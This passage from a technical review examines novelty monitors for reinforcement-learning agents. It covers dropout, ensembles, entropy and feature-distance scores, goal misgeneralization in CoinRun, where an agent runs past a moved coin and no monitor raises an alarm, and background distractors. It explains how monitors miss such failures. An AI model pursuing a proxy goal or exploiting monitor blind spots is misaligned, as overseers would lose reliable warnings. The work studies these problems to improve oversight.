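In their 2019 experiments, Sedlmeier and colleagues trained agents on a grid of 12 × 4 squares, divided by a wall with openings. The agent started at a random position in the left half and had to reach a random goal in the right half. It lost 1 point per step and gained 100 for reaching the goal. For the novelty test, they swapped the start and goal sides.

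The four networks compared each had two hidden layers of 64 units. Two used dropout, one with a fixed rate of 5% and one with a learned rate, and their scores came from ten passes. The other two were bootstrap ensembles with ten heads, one with a prior and one without.

Over 10,000 training episodes, the ensembles' uncertainty fell in the original grid and stayed higher in the mirrored one. The prior widened this gap. Dropout was unreliable at both rate settings. Its uncertainty sometimes rose with training, and although it was higher in the mirrored grid early on, the order later reversed. If training had stopped after the reversal, a monitor using dropout uncertainty would have given the original grid a higher novelty score than the mirrored one. The learned dropout rate, which was meant to adapt to the data, didn't help.

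In *Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues (2020) changed the tasks more gradually. In the grid, each of seven new configurations moved the range of starting positions one column further right and the range of goals one column further left. In a simulated moon landing, five configurations moved the landing pad further from its usual area. The dropout networks all used learned dropout rates and 40 or 80 forward passes. A state was flagged when its uncertainty was more than one standard deviation above the training average, a threshold that would flag about 16% of normal states if the scores were Gaussian.

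The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and the share of novel cases detected (recall):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| | Grid, configurations 1 to 5 | Moon landing, configurations 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Learned-rate dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

A monitor that always raised the alarm would have an F1 score of 0.667 on equal numbers of normal and novel samples. The ensembles' lowest score is barely above that, and most of the dropout range is below it. Where dropout scored 0.020, it must have caught only 1% or 2% of the novel samples, if the two groups were similar in size.

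The low end of the ensembles' range is partly due to how the test defines novelty. In the first new grid configuration, four of the five starting columns and four of the five goal columns also occur in training. About 64% of the episodes could have been training episodes, yet the test counts them all as novel. That share falls to zero by configuration 5, so the ensembles' scores would tend to rise even if they got no better at recognising genuinely new positions.

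The moon-landing test also lacks a simple baseline for comparison. The observations include the coordinates of the landing pad, and from configuration 3 onwards the pad's horizontal position is always outside the training range. A rule that checked this one number would detect every such episode without using the agent's network.

Sedlmeier and colleagues also compared uncertainty with the return in the grid. For a ten-head ensemble with a prior, uncertainty rose as the return fell. For dropout with 80 passes, uncertainty dropped sharply between configurations 2 and 3, even though the return fell there too. A monitor based on dropout would therefore have become less likely to raise an alarm as the agent's performance got worse. The ensemble's result is encouraging, but its uncertainty and the return could both depend on the size of the change. The comparison also uses averages for each configuration,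 so it doesn't show whether the more uncertain episodes within a configuration had lower returns.

### Altered physics and corrupted images

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro tested dropout, ensembles and *DropConnect*, which disables individual connections instead of whole units. Their tasks were CartPole (balancing a pole on a cart), Pendulum (swinging a pendulum upright) and the video game Pong. They chose altered versions of these tasks in which the trained agent failed, so the results can't show how often these methods would flag changes that don't hurt the agent's performance.

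The scores below are AUROCs averaged over five trials. In the first two rows, each method has the change on which it did best.

| Task and change | Dropout | DropConnect | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, altered physics | 0.712 | 0.880 | 0.883 |
| Pendulum, altered physics | 0.684 | 0.636 | 0.602 |
| Pong, strongest random noise | not reported | 0.815 | 0.825 |
| Pong, mildest motion blur reported | not reported | 0.695 | 0.897 |
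| Pong, mildest pixelation reported | not reported | 0.589 | 0.823 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that ensembles work best overall and that dropout does best on Pendulum. Their comparison is uneven because the methods were often compared on different changes to the environment. On Pendulum, dropout's best result came from a pole five times heavier, while the ensemble's came from a pole a tenth of the usual length. In CartPole, DropConnect and the ensemble scored almost the same on the only change included in both results, a pole four times longer. The headline figures are also the best of five trials, so they overstate typical performance. DropConnect's best CartPole score was 0.992, but its average on the same change was 0.824.

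In Pong, detection became easier as random noise increased but harder as motion blur or pixelation increased. The ensemble's average AUROC rose from 0.635 to 0.825 with noise, but fell from 0.897 to 0.834 with blur and from 0.823 to 0.634 with pixelation. Unlike noise, which adds detail to the picture, blur and pixelation remove it. The network may then respond more weakly, which would leave less room for the predictions to differ.

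The Pendulum agents used DDPG and had lower scores than the value-only agents in the other two tasks. The task or the algorithm may explain this, but bounded actions are another possible cause. A policy that limits its torque with tanh outputs 0.995 of the maximum when the input to tanh is 3 and 0.9999 when it is 5, so dropout could change the input a great deal while hardly changing the action.

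### Random outcomes and missing knowledge

An outcome can be hard to predict even in a familiar state. If a coin toss decides whether a brick in a version of Breakout is worth 0 or 20 points, an agent can't learn to predict which, however much it practices. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, and a novelty monitor should ignore it.

*Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (Charpentier, Senanayake and colleagues, 2022) separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty by having the network predict both an average return and a spread. With dropout, each pass k gives an average μ_k and a spread σ_k. The average of the σ_k measures aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the μ_k measures epistemic uncertainty. For the coin-toss brick, three passes might each give an average of 10 and a spread of 10, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero. For an unfamiliar screen,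 they might give averages of 4, 10 and 16, each with a spread of 1, so the epistemic uncertainty is 24.

They added four methods of estimating uncertainty to value networks and trained them on CartPole, the moon landing and Acrobot, in which the agent swings up a two-part arm. For the novelty test, they replaced every state with random noise. Dropout detected the noise poorly, but so did ensembles of separately trained networks. The other two methods did very well:

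- *Deep kernel learning* applies a Gaussian process to the network's features. Its uncertainty grows as the features move away from a set of learned reference points.
- The *posterior network* estimates how common the features are for each action and treats that density as an amount of evidence. Its starting assumption counts as 1 unit of evidence. A familiar state with 99 units therefore relies on the network for 99% of its estimate, while a novel state with 0.01 units relies on it for about 1%.

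Like distance and density scores, both methods therefore depend on where the features lie, but they train the features and the uncertainty estimate together. The posterior network was the only one of the four whose uncertainty fell during training.

The result for ensembles conflicts with the earlier studies. The ensembles of Charpentier and colleagues had no priors, and pure noise is a different kind of novelty from a goal on the wrong side of a wall. Noise can also push a network far outside its usual range of inputs, where neither dropout nor an ensemble is guaranteed to give more varied outputs. Ensembles did better overall in these experiments, but a developer would still need to test one on the kinds of change the agent is likely to meet. All of the tasks were small, so the results provide little evidence about large robot policies.

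### Policy entropy

The entropy of the action probabilities, mentioned earlier, is a much cheaper score:

H(s) = −Σ_c π(c|s) × ln π(c|s),

where π(c|s) is the probability of action c. Breakout probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.11, and three equal probabilities have the maximum of 1.10. The calculation needs no extra passes, no second network and no training with dropout.

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability across actions, which is only loosely related to novelty. It can be high on a familiar screen where all three actions are about equally good, and it can fall as the features move away from the training data, as in the earlier one-feature example. Gal and Ghahramani describe this overconfidence in classifiers, and Charpentier and colleagues note that standard policy networks with rectified units show it on extreme inputs.

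Entropy may be useless for detecting novelty when actions are continuous. DDPG outputs a single deterministic action, so it has no entropy to measure. Other agents sample each action from a Gaussian, often with a standard deviation that is learned but is the same for every observation. In that case, every observation gets the same entropy score, because a Gaussian's entropy depends only on its standard deviation.

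Dropout can separate a policy's uncertainty due to limited training data from its uncertainty due to several actions being similarly good, but it requires extra forward passes. The monitor averages the action probabilities over the passes, calculates the entropy of that average, and subtracts the average entropy of the individual passes.

| Probabilities of "left" and "right" in two passes | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Difference |
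|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

In the first row, both passes rate the actions as equally good, which may be correct. In the second, each pass strongly favours a different action. Plain entropy, calculated from the average, is the same for both rows, while the difference is high only for the second. The difference still can't detect a novel screen on which every pass strongly favours the same action.

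## A change the features do not register: the moved coin in CoinRun

CoinRun is one of the Procgen platform games. The agent starts at the left end of a level and has to jump over pits and avoid enemies and buzzsaws to reach a coin, the only source of reward. A program generates a new layout for each level, but the coin is always at the far right.

In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained a PPO agent on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on new levels with the coin in a random place. The agent still avoided the obstacles and reached the right-hand end, but it collected the coin only when it happened to run into it. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the test and showed an agent jumping repeatedly against the end wall, with the coin in view behind it.

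The revised version of the 2021 paper calls this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it had trained for a different goal. Armstrong and colleagues define it with two reward functions, the intended reward R and an alternative R′:

- in training, the agent's policy is close to the best policy for R and also to the best policy for R′
- after the change, it is close to the best policy for R′ but not to the best policy for R

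Here R rewards touching the coin and R′ rewards reaching the right-hand end. The definition describes behaviour, so it applies whether or not the network stores a goal.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the original definition doesn't specify how low the reward has to be to count as a failure. This matters in CoinRun because an agent that runs to the right picks up many coins by accident. The standard agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained got the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A program that chose at random among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

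### Asking an expert for help

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether a monitor could detect the moved coin in time to prevent the failure. They trained one PPO agent on ordinary levels and a second, the expert, on levels with moved coins. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. Whenever the monitor raised an alarm, the expert chose the action for that one step.

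The coin was worth 10 points and every other outcome was worth 0, so an average reward of 6 means the agent got the coin in 60% of levels. Asking for help did not reduce the reward. Because the cost of an expert's time depends on the application, Trinh and colleagues compared rules at the same *ask-for-help percentage*, the share of steps on which the expert acted. For example, if a level takes 200 steps and each request deducts 0.1 points, asking on 10% of steps deducts 2 points per level. Help then improves the total score only if it raises the success rate by more than 20 percentage points.

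Five of the rules measured confidence from the agent's action output, using the highest action probability, the probability of the action taken, the raw score (*logit*) behind either probability, or the entropy. Two more applied Deep SVDD, the learned-boundary method described earlier, to the raw image or the penultimate-layer features. Trinh and colleagues plot the rewards as curves, which show the following order.

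| Who or what decided when to ask | Reward | When it asked |
|---|---|---|
| Five confidence rules | better than no help, with no significant difference between the five | mostly at the right-hand wall |
| Deep SVDD on raw images | barely better than the confidence rules | not reported |
| Deep SVDD on features | clearly better than the confidence rules | throughout the level, with no link to the coin |
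| Random requests | significantly better than the confidence rules, about equal to Deep SVDD | throughout the level |
| Policy trained on the moved-coin levels, using raw images | far better than all the rules above | when the coin appeared mid-level |
| Policy trained on the moved-coin levels, using the agent's features | far better than all the rules above | near ledges |

The two trained policies used reward in the test levels to learn when to call the expert, much like the oracle policies in YRC-Bench. Both did better than the expert playing alone.

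Random requests do well because they often come before the agent has passed the coin. Suppose ten steps decide whether the agent lands on the coin or jumps over it. A monitor that calls the expert at random on 10% of steps has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of calling it at least once during those ten, while a monitor that concentrates its calls at the end wall has almost no chance. Late requests also achieve less because the expert acts for one step at a time. The expert may step back towards the coin, but unless the monitor calls it again, the agent will probably run to the right on the next step.

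### Late alarms and unrelated alarms

According to the paper's abstract, an agent using methods based on its internal state asks for help only after it has made mistakes. The detailed results support this for the confidence rules, since the agent rarely asked for help under them when it met the coin mid-level. They don't support it for Deep SVDD on the features, since the agent then asked throughout the level, though its requests had nothing to do with the coin.

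How often the confidence rules asked is also informative. Trinh and colleagues set the thresholds at percentiles of the scores from ordinary levels. A threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence, for example, flags 20% of ordinary steps. In the moved-coin levels, it flagged very nearly 20% as well, and the same was true at other percentiles. The overall distribution of confidence had therefore hardly changed, so these scores would have an AUROC close to 0.5 for telling moved-coin steps from ordinary ones. (The expert's actions changed which screens the agent reached, so this is only approximate.)

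Trinh and colleagues suggest that the requests at the wall may come from the agent realising that there is no coin. A simpler explanation doesn't require the network to represent the coin. In training, the level ended when the agent reached the coin at the far right, so the agent had little or no experience of standing at the wall with the level still running. Nothing in training rewarded decisive action probabilities there.

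### How the same gap can cause the failure and hide it

The moved coin can cause a failure without an alarm in four steps.

1. **The coin and the level end coincide.** In every training level, a policy that goes to the coin and a policy that goes to the right-hand end finish in the same place.
2. **The reward doesn't separate them.** Both policies earn the same, so training has no direct reason to prefer one. Koch and colleagues suspect that the agent learns to move right because this is simpler in terms of actions.
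3. **The features need not encode the coin.** Obstacles affect which action is best, so the network has to respond to them. It can find the end of the level from the wall alone.
4. **The score and the action both stay normal.** Suppose that removing the coin from a mid-level screen would not change f(s). The screen then has the same features as one without a coin, which is what mid-level screens looked like in training. Its novelty score is the same, by the identical-features argument, and so are its action probabilities.

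In this extreme case, the features lack the information required both to go to the coin and to detect that it has moved, so the agent runs past the coin and the monitor raises no alarm.

The third step is only that the features can leave out the coin. The evidence on whether they actually do is mixed.

### Is the coin really missing from the features?

Trinh and colleagues conclude, mainly from the two trained policies, that the agent's features don't capture the coin's existence. The policy given raw images called the expert on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and on none when it was absent. The policy given the agent's features called the expert on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It called the expert near ledges, where the coin often lay, so that the expert could guide the landing.

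This is reasonable evidence, since a policy rewarded for getting the coin would have benefited from using any coin signal it could easily extract. But it is indirect, because nobody trained the policy to report the coin. Asking for help near ledges already earned a high reward, so a faint coin signal may have added little. Request rates are also a poor measure of what a policy can detect. The raw-image policy's requests depended completely on the coin, but if we treated each request as a prediction that the coin is present, it would be right only 55.7% of the time on a balanced set of steps, because the policy didn't need help on most steps.

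The agents' behaviour doesn't settle the question either. The agent trained by Armstrong and colleagues did 3.63 percentage points better than the program that only moved right. The coin might have a small effect on the agent's actions, but they think the gap may just reflect the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and getting stuck.

#### A network with a coin detector

Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding RL Vision*, found features that respond to coins in a PPO agent trained on CoinRun for about 2 billion steps. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. They recorded the activations of a hidden layer on a few thousand screens and used *non-negative matrix factorisation* to describe them as sums of a small number of patterns. They then looked at the parts of the screen where each pattern was strongest. In the third of the network's five convolutional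 (image-processing) layers, one pattern responded strongly to coins, and others responded to buzzsaws, enemies or the edges of platforms.

The results may conflict because the two groups examined different layers. In the network of Hilton and colleagues, two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones come between the layer with the coin pattern and the output. Information about the coin could be lost in those layers. Trinh and colleagues took their features for Deep SVDD from the penultimate layer, so an earlier layer might have given them a better monitor.

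However, a detail in the earlier study suggests that information about the coin can reach the penultimate features. When a curved yellow-brown shape in the background appeared next to a wall, the critic's estimate of the chance of success jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. Hilton and colleagues traced this to the network mistaking the shape for a coin. The actor and critic share every layer except their outputs, and the critic computes its output directly from the penultimate features, so those features must have changed too. This is only one frame, picked out because the estimate was unusual, but it is hard to explain if the features never carry any information about coins.

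The shape was next to a wall, where real coins always appeared in training. A network might respond to a coin there but not in the middle of a level. Hilton and colleagues also note that coins never appeared in the left half of the screen, because the agent is always in the centre and the coin was always ahead of it. Once the agent jumps over a moved coin, the coin is behind it, in a part of the screen where the network never had to recognise one.

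The agents also differed in other ways. The 2020 agent had about ten times as much training as the one in the original moved-coin test, fewer convolutional layers, and a slightly different version of the game that displays the agent's speed in the corner of the screen. These differences don't explain the behaviour, because the published 2020 model also ignored the coin when researchers ran it on levels with moved coins. Those levels lacked the speed display, which made them even less familiar to that model. The researchers also repeated the pattern analysis on moved-coin levels with their own agent. Coins now appeared in several patterns, mixed with buzzsaws or coloured ground, and no pattern corresponded to coins regardless of their surroundings.

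Koch and colleagues also mapped which pixels most affected their critic's predictions. The end wall had a large effect, while the coin did only occasionally. They conclude that the wall seems more important but that the coin may still matter somewhat.

#### What would settle it

The usual way to test whether features contain some piece of information is to train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts it from the frozen network's features. *Sliding Puzzles Gym* (2024) froze the image-processing layers of agents that solve picture puzzles and trained a one-layer classifier for each agent to recover the arrangement of the pieces. Agents whose features allowed more accurate probes tended to learn the puzzle in fewer steps. A probe for the coin's position in CoinRun would have to be trained on levels with moved coins, because in ordinary levels it could score perfectly by detecting the end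 wall.

A successful probe would show that the features contain information about the coin, but not that the agent uses it. A failed probe would be harder to interpret, because the probe may be too simple or have too few examples. Searching for individual coin features is even less conclusive. For example, *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) studied a network trained on data from a neutrino detector. A linear probe predicted errors in the estimated direction of particles with an AUROC of 0.925, but a search for single learned features that did the same found none that passed the paper's tests.

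Hilton and colleagues edited their network to remove the pattern it used to detect buzzsaws, and the share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%. When they made the buzzsaws invisible instead, the original network lost 32.20% of levels to them, so the edited network must have had other ways to detect buzzsaws.

A more direct test would be to take screens with a moved coin, redraw each one without the coin, and compare the features of each pair. If they are identical in every pair, that layer does not represent the coin. If they differ, the size and direction of the difference matter. Suppose one feature is 1 when there is a coin and another is 1 when there is an end wall. In training the two always match, so subtracting the second from the first gives a value near 0, with a variance of perhaps 0.01. A coin in the middle of a level raises that value to 1, ten standard deviations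 from normal. A Mahalanobis distance should detect this easily, even though each feature's value is familiar by itself. But if the network has merged the coin and the wall into a single "end of level" feature, a coin on its own may produce only a weak or ambiguous response.

The evidence therefore doesn't support the claim that the agent doesn't represent the coin at all. Trinh and colleagues showed that neither the action outputs nor Deep SVDD on the penultimate features gave a useful warning of a moved coin. This could be because the features don't encode the coin, or because they encode it only weakly or together with the end wall.

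### Varying the coin's position in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of levels. The more often the coin was placed randomly, the less often the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Random placement in only 2% of levels cut these failures to roughly a third of their original frequency.

So few levels can make such a difference because they are the only ones in which the reward favours going to the coin over going to the end, and the agent can't do better in them without using the coin's position. This holds even though they have little effect on the average reward. An agent that always runs to the right picks up 59% of moved coins by accident, so if these levels make up 2% of training, it loses only about 0.8% of its average reward by missing the rest.

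A small average loss can also leave the problem partly unsolved, because training may stop before it removes the last fraction of a percent. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares, mathematically and in small grid worlds, training for the highest average return with training to minimise the largest expected *regret*, the gap between the best possible return and the agent's own. In the CoinRun example, the average loss is only 0.8%, but the regret on moved-coin levels is 41% of the coin's value, so a worst-case objective still penalises the failure heavily. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximises average return, but not when it approximately minimises the largest expected regret. In the grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust than training on ordinary random levels, though it didn't always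 find a policy that met the theoretical standard.

Training with random coin positions would also affect the monitor, because the features would have to encode where the coin is and the reference set would include coins in the middle of levels. A moved coin would no longer be novel, so the monitor would now be right not to flag it. The agent would be better, but we would learn little about whether its features can reveal the next coincidence that the developers fail to notice.

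Many other coincidences in training could go unnoticed. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze. When they then gave it a choice between a yellow star and a red gem, it almost always went to the star. Colour and shape had identified the goal equally well in training, and the agent had come to rely on colour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent that learned to visit a series of locations by following a partner that knew the right order. The test included a partner that visited them in a very bad order.

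Armstrong and colleagues tried to separate the coin from the level end without using rewards from the new levels. Their method compared images from 50 moved-coin levels with the training data and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. After a person chose the coin, further training raised the success rate from 59.13% to 71.70%. This suggests that images of the new levels can reveal the ambiguity even when the original agent's behaviour doesn't. However, the method is proprietary, and Aligned AI, the company that sells it, ran the test.

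No one seems to have directly repeated the monitoring experiment with newer agents. The follow-up benchmark by Danesh and colleagues includes CoinRun, but it varies the difficulty of the levels, not the position of the coin. The network has to respond to the obstacles in a harder level for the agent to survive, so a monitor that does well there might still miss a moved coin.

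## Changes in appearance that do not affect the task

Unlike the moved coin, which mattered to the task but produced no useful warning, a new background doesn't affect the best action but may still set off an alarm on every frame. Whether it does depends largely on how training handled the background.

Suppose a Breakout agent sees a blue background for the first time. If it trained with many background colours, none of them related to the reward, then any response to colour would have made its actions slightly worse, and training would have weakened that response. Because of this *learned invariance*, the new background should hardly change the agent's features.

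If every training screen had a black background, training neither rewarded nor discouraged a response to background colour. The effect of a blue background then depends on the *leftover information* described earlier, and the features may change a lot, slightly or not at all.

The third possibility is *accidental correlation* with reward. Suppose the background turned blue during training whenever only a few bricks were left. Colour would then help predict the return, so training would strengthen the response to it, and a blue background behind a full wall could change the features a lot. Colour would still be a nuisance factor, because the best action is the same on a blue screen as on a black one, but an agent that relies on colour might no longer take that action. The same change of background can therefore be harmless for one agent and a task-relevant shift for another.

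### Backgrounds that went along with reward

*Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) defines *observational overfitting* as an agent's reliance on parts of the observation that don't affect how the task works. Its example is the video game Sonic the Hedgehog, where the agent earns reward for moving right. The agent trained on 47 levels and was tested on 11 others.

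Saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a network's output, highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner, along with clouds and background textures. The timer advances and the background scrolls backwards as the character runs forwards, so both correlate with progress. An agent that received only the scoreboard as input still reached the training target of 5,000 points. When Song and colleagues covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

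They also built a simple linear control task in which this can be worked out exactly. Each observation has two parts. One encodes the true state in the same way on every level, and the other encodes it in a way that differs between levels, like a background that scrolls with the player. On a single training level, either part is enough to recover the state, so a policy can mix them in any proportion α:

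action = α × (best action according to the fixed part) + (1 − α) × (best action according to the background part)

For example, suppose the best action equals the state, the state is 2, and both parts of the observation read 2 on the training level. With α = 0.8, the policy outputs 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 2 = 2, which is correct. On a new level where the background part reads −2, the same policy outputs 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. A policy with α = 1 would still output 2, but both policies earn the same reward in training. For a one-step version of the task, Song and colleagues prove that gradient descent does not remove the policy's dependence on the background. In their experiments, the gap between training and test performance grew roughly with the square root of the number of background dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions would roughly double the gap.

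The network's design also affects how readily an agent memorises backgrounds. In a variant that gave the agent only the background, no policy could work on new levels, and the agent could succeed in training only by memorising. The smallest of three image-processing networks memorised 30 levels but not 50, a slightly larger one memorised 2 but not 5, and the largest could not memorise 2. Two agents with the same training and similar returns may therefore differ a lot in how much background their features encode. All of this evidence comes from returns and saliency maps, not from the features themselves.

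#### Critics that recognise a level by its background

The background can be more useful to a critic than to an actor. *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) describes two levels of the Procgen game Ninja that begin with the same arrangement of platform and bombs but have different backgrounds. Moving right is best in both, but a PPO agent needed 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one. With 10 points for reaching the goal and γ = 0.99, the two starting positions are worth about 7.9 and 6.1.

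The end of the level is out of view at the start, so a critic can predict the values of both levels correctly only by using details such as the background. A PPO agent trained on 200 levels did predict a higher value for the level with the black background. When Raileanu and Fergus trained agents on more levels, up to 10,000, the predicted values for the opening screens generally became more alike. This fits Garcin and colleagues' finding that a critic with its own network holds more information about the level than an actor does.

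Predicted values are only indirect evidence about features, but another experiment by Raileanu and Fergus measured the agent's representation directly. They took 1,000 observations from 20 training levels, made ten copies of each with different backgrounds, and calculated how far the representation moved. They repeated this for five agents in Ninja and two other Procgen games. Two of the agents were their own designs:

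- DAAC gives the actor a separate network and trains it to predict *advantages* (how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour) instead of values. In the Ninja example, the advantages are nearly the same on the black level and the blue one.
- IDAAC also penalises the actor if a second network can tell from its features which of two observations came first in an episode. This discourages the features from encoding how much of the level remains.

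The representations of both agents changed less than those of PPO and PPG agents trained on the same 200 levels. Those of a PPO agent trained on 10,000 levels sometimes changed even less, as expected if it had learned invariance. Changes in the action probabilities did not differ significantly between the agents, but that comparison is inconclusive because some actions are interchangeable. In Ninja, for instance, two actions move the agent to the right.

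This is the most useful of these experiments for a monitor, but it doesn't measure novelty. Raileanu and Fergus define the representation as the final vector before the softmax, which could mean the raw action scores rather than the penultimate features. If so, the measurement would miss any feature movement that doesn't affect the action. A feature can also move without looking novel. Suppose one critic feature is +1 on black levels and −1 on blue ones. Swapping the background moves that feature by 2, but the reference set already contains both values, so the new value may look familiar.

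### Backgrounds that never varied

*The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) tested agents that had trained without distractions. The agents trained for 500,000 steps on six simulated tasks, such as catching a ball in a cup, with a fixed background and constant lighting. The tests then changed the object colours, camera position or background, but kept the physics the same.

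The best agents lost half their score when colours could shift by up to 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. They lost as much when the camera angle could change by up to 18 degrees and its distance by a modest amount, or when a video was blended into the background at less than 10% strength.

Accidental correlation is an unlikely explanation, because a backdrop that never changes can't correlate with reward. Leftover sensitivity is more plausible because, as Stone and colleagues point out, every change in the original images came from something relevant to the task, so the agents had no opportunity to learn which changes to ignore.

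Stone and colleagues measured only the return, but a fall in return is evidence that the features changed, because a new background can change the agent's actions only by changing the features on at least some frames. An unchanged return doesn't show that the features stayed the same.

The results also make it risky to call a visual change harmless without running the agent. A faint video behind a robot doesn't alter the best action, but a monitor that flagged it would have correctly warned of failure. Changes can also do more harm together than their separate effects suggest. In one comparison, agents that had trained with distractions kept 84% of their score under camera changes, 93% under colour changes and 83% under background changes. With all three together they kept 33%, compared with the roughly 65% expected if the effects simply multiplied.

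### Features trained to ignore distractors

Developers can also train for invariance directly. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, use *bisimulation*, which treats two states as equivalent if they give the same rewards and lead to equivalent states. Their method compares random pairs of observations, i and j, and trains the network so that

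distance between features = |r_i − r_j| + γ × (distance between predicted next features),

where r_i and r_j are the rewards. Two screens that show a robot in the same pose in front of different videos have the same reward, so the first term is zero. If the features still encode the video, the predicted next features differ as well. With a feature distance of d on both sides, the equation becomes d = γd, which holds only if d = 0. Training should therefore remove the video from the features.

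The same equation suggests that the last traces of differences in appearance may disappear slowly from the features. If γ is 0.99 and the features are 3 apart, the target distance is 2.97, so training pulls them together only weakly at each step.

Zhang, McAllister and colleagues tested simulated robots in front of a plain background, moving coloured circles and natural videos. A method that learns to reconstruct the image generally did best on the plain background, while bisimulation did substantially better than the other methods on the videos. An agent trained with the circles could also handle videos it had never seen. On a simulated motorway, where clouds, shadows and wall colours are irrelevant, the bisimulation agent drove 179 metres on average, compared with 123 for an agent that learned directly from the pixels.

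These are returns or closely related measures. The evidence about features is a t-SNE plot, a two-dimensional map that tries to keep similar items close together. Screens with similar robot poses landed near each other even when their backgrounds looked very different. Such a map doesn't preserve exact distances, so it can't rule out a small trace of the background in the features that a Mahalanobis distance would magnify. The paper leaves detecting unfamiliar observations to future work.

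Perfect invariance would also have a drawback for a monitor. Zhang, McAllister and colleagues prove that exact bisimulation groups depend only on factors that affect current or future reward. They note that features learned for walking should transfer to running but not to picking up objects, because objects have no effect on the reward for walking. A monitor that used those features would raise no false alarms when the wallpaper changed, but it might miss an unfamiliar object on the floor.

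### Two harmless backgrounds and one alarm

None of these four studies computed a novelty score. It is hard to find tests from 2025 and 2026 that change only a task's appearance and report a score from the agent's features, though some may exist. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, for example, includes colour shifts in its robot tests but doesn't measure feature distance.

A small example shows why neither the return nor the distance that features move can stand in for a novelty score. Suppose a Breakout agent has three independent Gaussian features with a mean of zero:

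- Feature A follows the ball and determines the action. Its variance is 4.
- Feature B follows the number of bricks left and doesn't affect the action. Its variance is also 4.
- Feature C carries a faint trace of background colour and doesn't affect the action. The background was always black in the reference set, so its variance is only 0.0025.

A blue background adds 0.5 to feature B, and a green one adds 0.5 to feature C. Feature A stays the same in both cases, so the agent plays exactly as before. For three features, the 95% threshold on the squared Mahalanobis distance is 7.81.

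| Background | Change in return | Distance the features move | Average squared Mahalanobis distance | Share of frames flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | none | 0 | 3 | 5% |
| Blue | none | 0.5 | 3.06 | about 5% |
| Green | none | 0.5 | 103 | nearly all |

The blue background adds 0.5²/4, or about 0.06, to the average squared distance, while the green background adds 0.5²/0.0025, or 100. Measuring return would not reveal this difference, and neither would measuring how far the features moved, since both backgrounds move them by 0.5.

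A nearest-neighbour score would rise less. If the features aren't normalised and the nearest stored point is typically 0.2 away, blue frames would stay at about that distance, while green frames would be √(0.2² + 0.5²), or about 0.54, away. Green frames would still stand out, but their scores would be less than three times the usual value, compared with about 34 times the average under the Mahalanobis monitor.

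The task gives no reason for a monitor to score green higher than blue, and another training run with different starting weights could reverse the result. Testing a monitor on one or two harmless colours is therefore weak evidence of how it will respond to another. Scores were also hard to predict from appearance in the Atari tests on screens from other games, where large visual differences did not reliably produce high scores.

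### Missing patterns and new ones

Research on image classifiers suggests that the kind of visual change may matter more than its size. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) builds on Dietterich and Guyer's *familiarity hypothesis*, which holds that deep novelty detectors respond mainly to the absence of familiar patterns and much less to new ones.

Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" adds 4 for ears, 3 for a muzzle and 3 for fur, and the detector treats a low top score as a sign of novelty. An ordinary dog scores 10, and so does a dog next to an animal the network has never seen, because its ears, muzzle and fur are all visible. A dog with its muzzle behind a fence scores 7. The detector is more likely to flag the partly hidden dog than the unknown animal.

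*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* concludes that detectors that depend only on familiar patterns consistently miss anomalies made up of patterns the network captures poorly. It proposes counting whatever the network's features fail to explain in an image as evidence of novelty, and reports that this reduces the misses. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) describes a related problem, the "familiarity trap", in which classifiers confidently mistake new categories for familiar ones that closely resemble them.

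For a Breakout agent, the hypothesis predicts that a background full of strange shapes will cause little alarm as long as the ball, paddle and bricks stay easy to see. A pale background that makes the ball hard to see should cause more alarm, because the units that respond to the ball would be less active. This would be useful for predicting failure, since the agent also needs to see the ball. But the monitor would tend to miss a new hazard alongside the familiar objects.

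There are reasons to doubt that the hypothesis carries over fully:

- Adding the same amount to every action score leaves a policy's action probabilities unchanged, so the highest score need not indicate how familiar a screen is.
- The output of a value network can be low on a very familiar screen, such as one where the ball is about to fall past the paddle.
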